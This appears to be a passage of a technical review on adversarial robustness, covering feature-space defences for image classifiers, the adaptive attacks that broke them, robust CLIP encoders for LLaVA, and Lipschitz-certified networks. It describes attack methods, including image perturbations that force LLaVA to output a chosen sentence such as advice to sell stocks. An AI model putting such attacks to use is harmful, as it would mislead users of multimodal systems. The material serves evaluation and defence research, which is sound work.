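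On simple tasks with two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60 percent. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the first layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers stayed about the same, and the number in the last two groups of blocks rose up to fourfold. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the late layers disappeared.

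Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it must give some up. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten. However, the fourfold gain is relative to the same layer before adversarial training. It means more superposition in the strict sense only if the number of effective features exceeds the number of channels. Another concern is that the training budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. These values are common for handwritten digits but, if measured on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, are at least three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

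## Defences that separate, filter or combine features, under adaptive attack

Some defences against attacks that move features train the network to keep different classes' features further apart. Others filter out the disturbance before it reaches the last layers, or base the decision on several layers at once. Researchers reported substantial robust accuracy for all three kinds, but later attacks usually reduced it sharply, sometimes to zero. Some of the first tests had used too few attack steps, others had relied on masked gradients, and a few had used attacks that did not take the defence into account.

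### Pushing classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that adversarial examples arise because the features of different classes lie so close together that a small perturbation can move an image from one class into another. Their defence gives each class a centre in feature space and trains the network to keep each class's features close to its own centre and away from the others.

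The defence does this at several layers. At each one, a small side branch first compresses the features into a shorter vector, f. The network learns the centres c along with its weights. For an image of class y, the extra loss at one layer is:

‖f − c_y‖ − average over the other classes j of ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

The first term pulls the image's features towards the centre of their own class. The second pushes them away from the other centres, and the third pushes the centres apart. Training starts with cross-entropy, so that rough clusters form, and then adds this loss.

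Mustafa and colleagues reported 46.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with only ten steps and a budget of 0.03, just below 8/255. That version of their defence also used adversarial training, and the version without it reached 27.2 percent.

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on a ResNet-110 that Mustafa and colleagues had released, and measured a robust accuracy of 0.28 percent. They list the originally reported figure as 32.3 percent.

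Plain PGD would have exposed most of the problem. With 100 steps and five restarts, it reduced accuracy to between 4.4 and 17.0 percent, depending on the step size. The most effective step size was twice the perturbation budget, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other in one step. Croce and Hein suspect that when such large steps work best, the defence has made the loss too irregular for ordinary gradient steps, and PGD is working as a kind of guided random search. The original figure was therefore probably too high because the attack was short and the gradients were somewhat misleading.

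AutoAttack was run on a model with a lower reported figure, so its result does not directly refute the 46.7 percent. Mustafa and colleagues' code page includes a script for training with PGD, but its results table lists only 31.1 percent under PGD. Even if the 46.7 percent is accurate, it is about what adversarial training achieves without class centres. Croce and Hein list a reported figure of 47.0 percent for Mądry and colleagues' larger network, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 44.0 percent.

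### A margin without a limit on reach

Mustafa and colleagues also stated that an attack must fail if the margin between classes exceeds 2λ, where the reach λ is the greatest distance that an allowed perturbation can move the features.

Suppose an image's clean features sit exactly at their own centre, and the nearest other centre is a distance m away. If an attack moves the features by at most λ, they end up at most λ from their own centre and, by the triangle inequality, at least m − λ from any other. Their own centre is certain to remain the nearest if m − λ > λ, or m > 2λ. Features that start some way from their centre need a larger m for the same guarantee.

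The condition is sound, but the loss encourages only a larger m. It does not limit λ, because it measures where clean images land and not how far an attacker could move them.

Suppose two centres are 2 apart and the reach is 1.5. The condition requires a distance of more than 3, so an attack may succeed; it could, for example, leave the features 1.5 from the right centre and 0.5 from the wrong one. Now suppose the network multiplies all its features by ten. The centres are 20 apart, but the reach is 15, and the same perturbation leaves the features 15 from the right centre and 5 from the wrong one. If clean features are at their centres, the loss falls from −4 to −40. This is a great improvement by the training objective, but the attacker needs the same change to the pixels as before.

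Real training can do more than multiply the features by ten. The loss also tightens each cluster relative to the distance between centres, which scaling alone would not do. But tightly clustering clean images doesn't restrict where attacked images go. Sridhar's penalty on small concept distances has a similar weakness.

A developer could directly limit how far a perturbation can move the features by bounding the layers' Lipschitz constants. Another option is to compute the loss on attacked images, as adversarial training does. Training then reduces ‖f − c_y‖, the distance between an attacked image's features f and the centre c_y of its correct class.

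### Fixed centres

Fixing the class centres in advance prevents a network from spreading them by rescaling. Pang and colleagues built a defence this way, and Tramèr and colleagues chose it to represent methods that replace the usual training loss. The network g learns to map each image to a preset point μ for its class, and it assigns a new image to the class whose point is nearest.

This defence also failed when AutoAttack reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the original 31.4 percent to zero. Fixed centres hold m constant but do not limit the reach, so a network can place every clean photograph exactly on its centre and still let a small perturbation move it to another centre.

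The first evaluation missed this because the defence masks its gradients from PGD. Each of the network's scores is the negative distance to a centre, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the top score was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. With gaps that large, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein's results show how much the choice of loss matters here. The network's accuracy on clean images was 93.5 percent. AutoAttack's cross-entropy component lowered accuracy only to 89.5 percent, but the component whose loss ignores the scale of the network's scores reduced it to zero.

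Tramèr and colleagues first tried dividing the scores by a constant, which lowered robust accuracy only from 24 to 18 percent. They then abandoned the scores and attacked the features. For each wrong class i in turn, they solved:

minimise over δ: ‖g(x + δ) − μ_i‖², within the budget

This attack reduced accuracy to less than 0.5 percent at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It is the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues, except that it matches the image's features to a class centre instead of to the features of a guide photograph. The attacker can take this target from the defence itself, much as attackers could use the class averages stored by OpenMax.

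### Shaping features during adversarial training

Defences that constrain features have held up better when they include adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested several on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. Mao and colleagues' defence uses metric learning to bring an attacked image's features close to those of clean images in the same class. Kumari and colleagues' defence also trains the network against perturbations of a hidden layer. The table compares these defences with the class-centre defences and with two networks that had only adversarial training.

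| Defence | Network | Clean | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned centres, released model | ResNet-110 | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Fixed centres | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Fixed centres, adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Metric learning, adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.2% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| Hidden-layer perturbations, adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.8% | 53.0% | 49.1% |
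| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training alone (Engstrom and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 53.3% | 49.3% |

Adding adversarial training to the fixed centres raised robust accuracy from zero to 43.5 percent. The original figure of 55.0 percent was still 11.5 points too high, and the cross-entropy attack alone would not have corrected it.

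Metric learning and hidden-layer perturbations each did three to five points better than Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. This gain could come from shaping the features, but differences in the details of adversarial training can evidently help as much, since the ResNet-50 in the last row did as well as either method without any feature constraint. A fair test would train the same network twice with the same settings, once with the feature loss and once without.

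*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) continues this approach with a defence that pulls each image's features towards a prototype of its own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. This method trains on clean and attacked images together, which avoids the main weakness of the 2019 defence. The paper reports higher clean accuracy than leading methods but only "competitive" robustness. Its tests used PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest successful change), all standard attacks on the scores. Given what happened to the fixed centres, a test with an attack aimed directly at the prototypes would be more convincing.

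### Filtering the image

Liao and colleagues' first denoiser removed much of the perturbation from the pixels, but the remainder grew again inside the classifier. Their solution was to train the denoiser on the features instead. If D is the denoiser and φ_k is a late layer of the classifier, the loss is:

‖φ_k(D(x + δ)) − φ_k(x)‖

The classifier's weights stay fixed while D learns to produce an image whose late-layer features match those of the clean photograph. D may leave some of the perturbation in the pixels if what remains has little effect on those features. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes two variants, one that compares class scores and one that uses the classification loss.

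Liao and colleagues reported that the denoiser made the classifier more robust to white-box and black-box attacks. It also won first place by a large margin in a defence competition at the NIPS machine learning conference.

Athalye and Carlini then attacked the authors' own implementation, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). They ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. With f as the classifier, the problem is:

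maximise over δ: L( f(D(x + δ)), y ), within the budget

Accuracy fell to 0 percent, and every targeted attack succeeded. The attack needed no special technique, because D is a neural network and gradients can be computed through it directly. For another defence in the same paper, which randomly replaces pixels, Athalye and Carlini had to approximate a step that has no gradient.

The gap arises because "white-box" in the earlier tests meant that the attacker had the weights of the classifier f but ignored the denoiser D. D therefore only had to remove perturbations made for f. An attacker who includes D is attacking a deeper network that nobody has trained against its own adversarial examples.

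### Filtering the features

Xie and colleagues placed their filters inside the network, after seeing how much irrelevant activity attacks added to its feature maps. They inserted denoising blocks at several intermediate layers. They tried several kinds of filter, including ones that replace each activation with the mean or median of its neighbourhood. The best was non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over the whole map:

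new φ(i) = Σ_j w_ij φ(j), where the weights w_ij sum to 1

Positions with similar features get more weight, so a patch of fur is averaged mostly with other fur. Filtering can also erase useful detail, so the block adds its result to the original features through a shortcut connection instead of replacing them.

Averaging works best on disturbances that differ from place to place. Suppose three positions show the same texture and should each have an activation of 10. If an attack changes them by +3, −2 and −1, their average is still 10. If it raises all three by 2, the average is 12, so the filter has removed none of the change. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for such coordinated changes.

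Xie and colleagues therefore used adversarial training to train the blocks and the rest of the network together, which is the important difference from Liao and colleagues' denoiser. At every training step, the attack passes through the current filters, so the network learns from perturbations already adapted to them.

*Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising* (2022) reports 55.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, compared with 27.9 percent for an earlier method. These figures compare two complete training recipes, so they don't measure how much the denoising blocks add to adversarial training. Much of the gap could come from the adversarial training itself.

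The blocks also helped win a contest in 2018. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, the network kept 50.6 percent accuracy against 48 attacks. A contest win is limited evidence, because the guided denoiser had also won a contest.

A stricter filter, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Xiao and colleagues used it in place of the usual ReLU. They intended it to make the gradients less useful to an attacker, because a tiny change to the image alters which activations survive and makes the scores jump.

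Tramèr and colleagues tested a version that keeps a tenth of the activations. They found that its scores stayed flat and then jumped suddenly, even when the image changed by less than 0.1 percent. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to the scores further away. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. Their attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 13.1 percent to zero, and from 50.0 to 0.16 percent for a version with adversarial training.

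The second result is worse than adversarial training alone would normally give. If the filter also prevents the attack used in training from finding harmful images, the network never learns to resist them.

AutoAttack did not reveal the full weakness of this defence. On another network with the same filter, Croce and Hein measured 18.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, down from a reported 52.4 percent. The black-box component, which uses no gradients, caused most of the drop. With more queries and restarts, that component reduced accuracy to 8.0 percent on 500 images.

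### Detectors that read features

Some defences use the features to detect an attack and reject the image. Feature matching can evade them, because a detector gives the same output for any two images whose features are identical to it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a system that classified CIFAR-10 images from a middle layer of a VGG network and rejected those with unusual class probabilities. When they matched that layer's features to those of a clean image from another class, the attack always succeeded. A second detector compared an image's class scores with and without added noise, and its inventors had reported catching 71 percent of attacks. Matching a clean image's scores cut this to 17 percent, or 10 percent for a more elaborate version, and averaging the objective over the noise cut it to zero. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel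 and colleagues (2022) found the same mistake in the original test of a later detector, which had attacked only the classifier, and they built a new attack that also matched the features of a clean image. Matching could in principle evade the sparse-autoencoder detector for Qwen2.5-VL-3B too, since identical activations produce identical sparse features, and the detector's good results on transfer attacks don't show whether it would catch such an attack. Matching is harder on adversarially trained networks, however, and Tramèr and colleagues expect that their score-matching attack would probably fail there.

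### Letting the layers vote

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that linear probes on middle layers still predicted the original class after an attack on the output. They turned this into a defence in which many layers vote on the label.

The network receives several versions of each picture. For CIFAR-10, these have resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, a small shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The defence enlarges them to a common size and stacks them as 12 input channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned the network on these stacks, then trained a linear classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' scores using a rule they call CrossMax.

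CrossMax is meant to stop an attacker from succeeding by fooling one layer very strongly, which averaging the scores would allow. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that class now has in any layer. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the scores come from layers of one network, because early layers are less accurate.

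Suppose an attack has fooled only layer C into giving "car" a very high score.

| | Dog, original | Car, original | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer C | 1 | 15 | −14 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 6.0 | −4.7 | −2.0 |
| Middle value | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

Averaging gives "car", whereas the median of the adjusted scores gives "dog". The second subtraction changes nothing here because each class's highest adjusted score is already zero. In general, this step favours a class that scores consistently well across layers over one that stands out in a single layer.

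Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the two subtractions on ten separately trained networks at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4 percent with neither subtraction, 4 percent with only the first, and 0 percent with only the second. It was 22 percent with both, and 0 percent with both in the opposite order. They took this as support for the rule. But the subtractions add no information about the image, so the rule could also have raised accuracy to 22 percent by making the attack harder to optimise.

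The best results without adversarial training came from combining three such networks. Under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the combination was about 72 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The leading RobustBench entries at the time scored 73.7 and 42.7 percent. The table shows how each part contributed.

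| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With layers voting | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so the 72 percent has a standard error of about four points.

The paper also reports lower accuracy under the individual attacks in the suite than under the suite as a whole. For the three combined networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 37.3 percent under one attack but 48.2 percent overall. Overall accuracy should not exceed accuracy under any single attack. It probably does here because the overall figure comes from running the finished images through the network again. With fresh random noise, the network can correctly classify an image that it got wrong during the attack.

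### How the vote failed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its released code. Their networks had 61.8 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, consistent with the results in the code's repository. They could not attack the strongest versions, because those models and their training code were not public.

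Two checks suggested that these figures were too high. One was a plot of the loss around an image, which had many sharp spikes. Fixing the random noise removed most of the spikes, and averaging over many draws of the noise smoothed the loss surface on a large scale.

The other check was a test that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed for attacks. The researcher replaces the network's last layer with one for which every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, so a sufficiently strong attack should succeed on every image. The original attack passed only 60 percent of the time.

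Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages. They measured accuracy on 100 images, with the budget still at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

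The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation. The attackers replaced it with a plain average of the layers' scores, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. These images worked better against it than images computed on the full defence itself, which suggests that CrossMax was not the source of the robustness.

CrossMax is hard to attack directly because each class's score depends largely on whichever layer ranks third. Raising that layer's score can change the ranking, and the next gradient then points to another layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this shifting as an advantage of the defence. A plain average of the layers' scores uses every layer at every step, so the gradient changes more smoothly.

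The final attack used up to 400 further steps and 100 random draws per step. A separate attack, which started with three times the allowed perturbation budget and shrank it to the limit, reduced accuracy to 13.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 percent on CIFAR-100. When an image counted as correct only if it withstood both attacks, accuracy was 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100.

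The probe experiments tested only perturbations made to fool one layer at a time, so they did not rule out a perturbation that fools many layers at once.

A simplified case shows how that is possible. Suppose each of n probes responds to a single direction in pixel space, and these directions are all at right angles to one another. A perturbation along one direction fools one probe and leaves the others unaffected. Adding n such perturbations of equal length, one along each direction, fools all the probes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the sum is only √n times as long as each one. With ten probes, the perturbation must be about 3.2 times as long, so independence between layers makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

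Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests of voting without multiple resolutions are consistent with this account, although real networks are not linear and a cap on the change to each pixel works differently from a limit on the perturbation's length. An ordinary network lost nearly all its robust accuracy at around 3/255, while one with CrossMax still had some at 5/255. Gradient masking may explain part of that gain.

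### A mistake in the first re-evaluation

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report made the defence look even weaker because of an error in the attack. Each stage of the attack limited its changes relative to the output of the previous stage instead of the original image. Each stage could add another 8/255, so after ten stages a pixel could have moved by 80/255, almost a third of the full brightness range.

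Stanislav Fort discovered the error and, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), reported perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe them as ten times too large. The 11 and 14 percent figures come from the corrected report, which includes results from a second team that had been attacking the defence independently. To avoid repeating the error, the attackers now save the finished images to disk and check them with a separate program.

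Fort maintains that the defence keeps some real robustness when attacks respect the limit. The corrected figures are consistent with this, since accuracy did not fall to zero as it did for the guided denoiser. But the defence's accuracy is still far below the 44 percent of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

Fort also argues that successful attacks within the limit often look meaningful to people. If a perturbation makes a cat look somewhat like a dog, it is less clear that the network has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found some perturbations of this kind, including one from "cat" to "dog", but others had no recognisable content.

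The original paper's broader hypothesis is that a model is robust if the attacks against it typically look interpretable. Many robust models do have interpretable gradients, but Zhang and colleagues point out that interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness, with this defence and an earlier one called ME-Net as counterexamples. They do credit the multi-resolution method with other uses. It can make a network's features easier to visualise, turn an ordinary CLIP model into a controllable image generator, and produce adversarial images that transfer to commercial multimodal models such as GPT-4.

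## Comparisons of robustly trained networks: do their features stay stable?

Adversarial training has withstood the attacks that broke most other defences, but its objective scores only the network's label predictions. A network could meet that objective by keeping its features stable under attack, or by letting them change in directions that its last layers ignore. Other methods target the features directly, either by training on attacked images or by using layers that can't amplify a change in their input.

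### Features that resist matching

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested feature matching on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The adversarial training limited the perturbation's overall size (its L2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel. For each network, they altered a source image to bring its penultimate features as close as possible to those of a target image, at first with no limit on the perturbation. With the ordinary network, the resulting image usually still looked like the source, although its features nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the resulting image resembled the target. This was also true when the search started from random noise, and when the target came from a class absent from the training data.

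Unlike Ganeshan and colleagues' reconstructions, the search had no penalty for unnatural pixels, so the recognisable content must come from the robust network itself.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of δ. A small change to the source brought the ordinary network's features close to the target's. The robust network's features stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Even under a tight limit, where the match remained poor, the altered image showed traces of the target.

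This result goes beyond what adversarial training requires, which is only a correct label for perturbations within a small budget. But a failed search doesn't prove that no small matching perturbation exists, and the experiment covers only the penultimate layer.

Individual features also became easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues adjusted an image to maximise one activation of the robust network, recognisable patterns such as stripes appeared, whichever image they started from. They took this as a sign that robust features are closer to human perception. But this closeness has limits, as the title of the later study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates.

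### Attacking the hidden layers directly

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They split an adversarially trained network at layer i into a first part h, which computes the activations, and a second part g, which computes the scores from them. They then ran PGD on the activations instead of the pixels:

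maximise over d: L( g(h(x) + d), y ), with every entry of d between −εᵢ and εᵢ

For each layer, εᵢ was proportional to the largest change that a pixel attack caused in any of the layer's activations, averaged over the test images. Under the attack with this εᵢ, the second part of the network was less accurate than the whole network was under a pixel attack. Accuracy generally fell as the split moved deeper, then recovered somewhat near the output.

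The two results are compatible, because an attacker who edits activations has far more freedom than one who edits pixels. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations, and a pixel attack changes one of them by 1 and the others by 0.1. That change has a Euclidean length of about 10. The activation attacker may change all 10,000 by 1, for a length of 100, and may choose the sign of each change. Most of those combinations may be impossible to produce from any image within the pixel budget.

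Kumari and colleagues' pixel attack supports this reading. It first finds a harmful change to the activations, then looks for a pixel perturbation that produces it, and repeats both steps. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the network's accuracy to 47.5 percent, about the same as ten steps of PGD (47.4 percent). It also worked best when it targeted the first or second layer, so it evidently gained little from the weakness of the deeper layers.

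Removing the weakness did improve robustness, however. Latent adversarial training starts from an adversarially trained network and fine-tunes it for a few passes through the data. At each step, the developer computes one perturbation of the pixels and another of the activations at a chosen layer, and minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

ω · L( f(x + δ), y ) + (1 − ω) · L( g(h(x) + d), y )

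The table compares this with the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and with a version that adds Gaussian noise to the hidden layer. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, noise | Attacked, latent | Clean, ordinary | Clean, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
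| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% | 91.8% | 89.9% |

All three versions began from the same network, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. Adding random noise to the hidden layer didn't reproduce it either. The figures are for the best layer on each dataset, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement remained in Croce and Hein's later test with AutoAttack.

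A follow-up, *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021), perturbs several hidden layers, using the sign of the gradient at each one.

### Robust encoders for multimodal models

An encoder that feeds other systems needs stable features even more than a classifier does. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE, which uses no labels. If φ_org is the original encoder and φ the new one, the loss for an image x is:

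max over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_org(x)‖²

PGD searches for the allowed perturbation that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. If the loss compared the new encoder only with itself, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every image the same features. The fixed reference prevents this, and it also prevents the encoder from lowering the loss by rescaling its features, which the learned class centres allowed. Because clean images keep nearly their old features, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

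Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that features close to the original ones give similar matches with text. For two image embeddings u and v and any text embedding t:

|cos(u, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ 2‖u − v‖ / ‖u‖

Suppose u has length 10 and an attack moves it by 0.5. No cosine can then change by more than 0.1. If the image originally had a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.05 with "cat", the gap of 0.25 can shrink by at most 0.2, so "dog" still scores higher.

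The table below compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. The caption scores (CIDEr) and question scores are for LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP. The last two columns give CLIP's own average accuracy on 13 classification datasets that it wasn't fine-tuned for. All attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked |
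|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

FARE kept much more of its performance on clean images than TeCoA did when both were trained with perturbations of the same size, and their robustness was similar. TeCoA fits the encoder to ImageNet's class names, and its loss doesn't depend on the length of the embedding, although LLaVA uses that length. Training with smaller perturbations preserves more performance on clean images but gives less robustness.

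Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent with the larger training budget. LLaVA also became somewhat more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255 and again at 4/255. With the more robust FARE encoder, none did, even after 10,000 steps. Other attacks at 4/255 still made the descriptions less accurate, cutting the caption score by more than half. M-Attack, the attack on commercial models, allows 16/255, four times the larger budget used in training.

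The procedure took two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, and used about 0.2 percent as much computation as training CLIP did.

Later methods changed the guidance or the scale. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into fine-tuning to avoid TeCoA's overfitting to class labels and FARE's lack of a language signal. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports small gains over FARE in LLaVA at 8/255, of 1.8 points in caption scores and 1.4 points in question accuracy on average.

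Adversarial training on a larger scale seems to help more. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several robust encoders inside multimodal models. On one benchmark, the model with the FARE encoder scored 67.1 on clean images and 40.9 under perturbations of size 4/255. With the best encoder from AdvXL, a family of large adversarially trained models, it scored 72.4 and 57.8.

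### Networks with a guaranteed limit

None of these methods proves that a stronger attack will fail, but such a proof is possible for a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain how the guarantee follows from the network's scores on a single image.

Let F(x) be the list of class scores and L its Lipschitz constant, with all lengths measured as L2 norms. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the scores change by some vector Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. Let y be the top class and j any other. The attack changes the gap between their scores by Δ_y − Δ_j, which is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 at position y, −1 at position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most:

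√2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

The label can't change while this is smaller than the margin M, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The guaranteed radius is therefore:

r = M / (√2 · L)

Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.5. The margin is 0.4 and the guaranteed radius is 0.4/1.414, or about 0.283. This barely covers a perturbation of length 72/255 (0.282) on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, but not one of length 108/255 (0.424). With L = 10 and the same scores, the guaranteed radius would be only 0.028. For the AlexNet whose layer-by-layer bound was about 793,000, it would be less than 0.00001 even with a margin of 10.

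Developers usually aim for a network Lipschitz constant of L = 1 by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. The features at every depth then move no further than the pixels do. Orthogonal weight matrices suit this purpose because they preserve the length of every vector. They also make the product of the layers' constants a much tighter bound on L than in ordinary networks, because they stretch all directions equally.

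Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. A developer can add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W is orthogonal, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. The developer can also train an unrestricted matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. A third approach keeps W orthogonal by moving it along the curved surface of orthogonal matrices at each training step.

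Limiting L isn't enough, because a network with tiny margins still gives tiny guarantees. The training loss must also increase the margins. A larger margin protects the label here because the architecture already limits how far an attacker can move the output, which the defence with learned class centres does not do.

The scheme does not work for standard attention, which multiplies tokens by weights that depend on products of tokens, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

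*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position across the image, and rotates them back. The shift lets neighbouring positions exchange information without changing any lengths. The table gives the share of images that the largest LipNeXt networks classified correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation up to the stated L2 length would change the classification.

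| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given | not given |

A second ImageNet network, trained for perturbations of length 1, had 41.0 percent clean accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy, up from 14.2 percent certified accuracy for the best earlier network in that comparison. The improvement was much smaller at length 36/255, where an earlier network with 86 million parameters and extra synthetic training images had already reached 40.7 percent.

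These lengths are short compared with those the usual per-pixel limits allow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is four times the longest perturbation in the table. The certified figures are lower bounds, because an image without a guarantee may still withstand every attack.

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches to certified L2 robustness. The guarantees from smoothing hold only with high probability, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

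### Units in a network and neurons in a monkey

Researchers often treat the primate visual system as the standard for robust vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested whether its neurons are really more stable than the units of a robust network. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps the animal recognise objects. For a site or unit with response r, they measured:

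sensitivity = average over images of [ max over allowed δ of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the response across ordinary images. Dividing by it puts neurons, which fire in spikes per second, on the same scale as artificial units.

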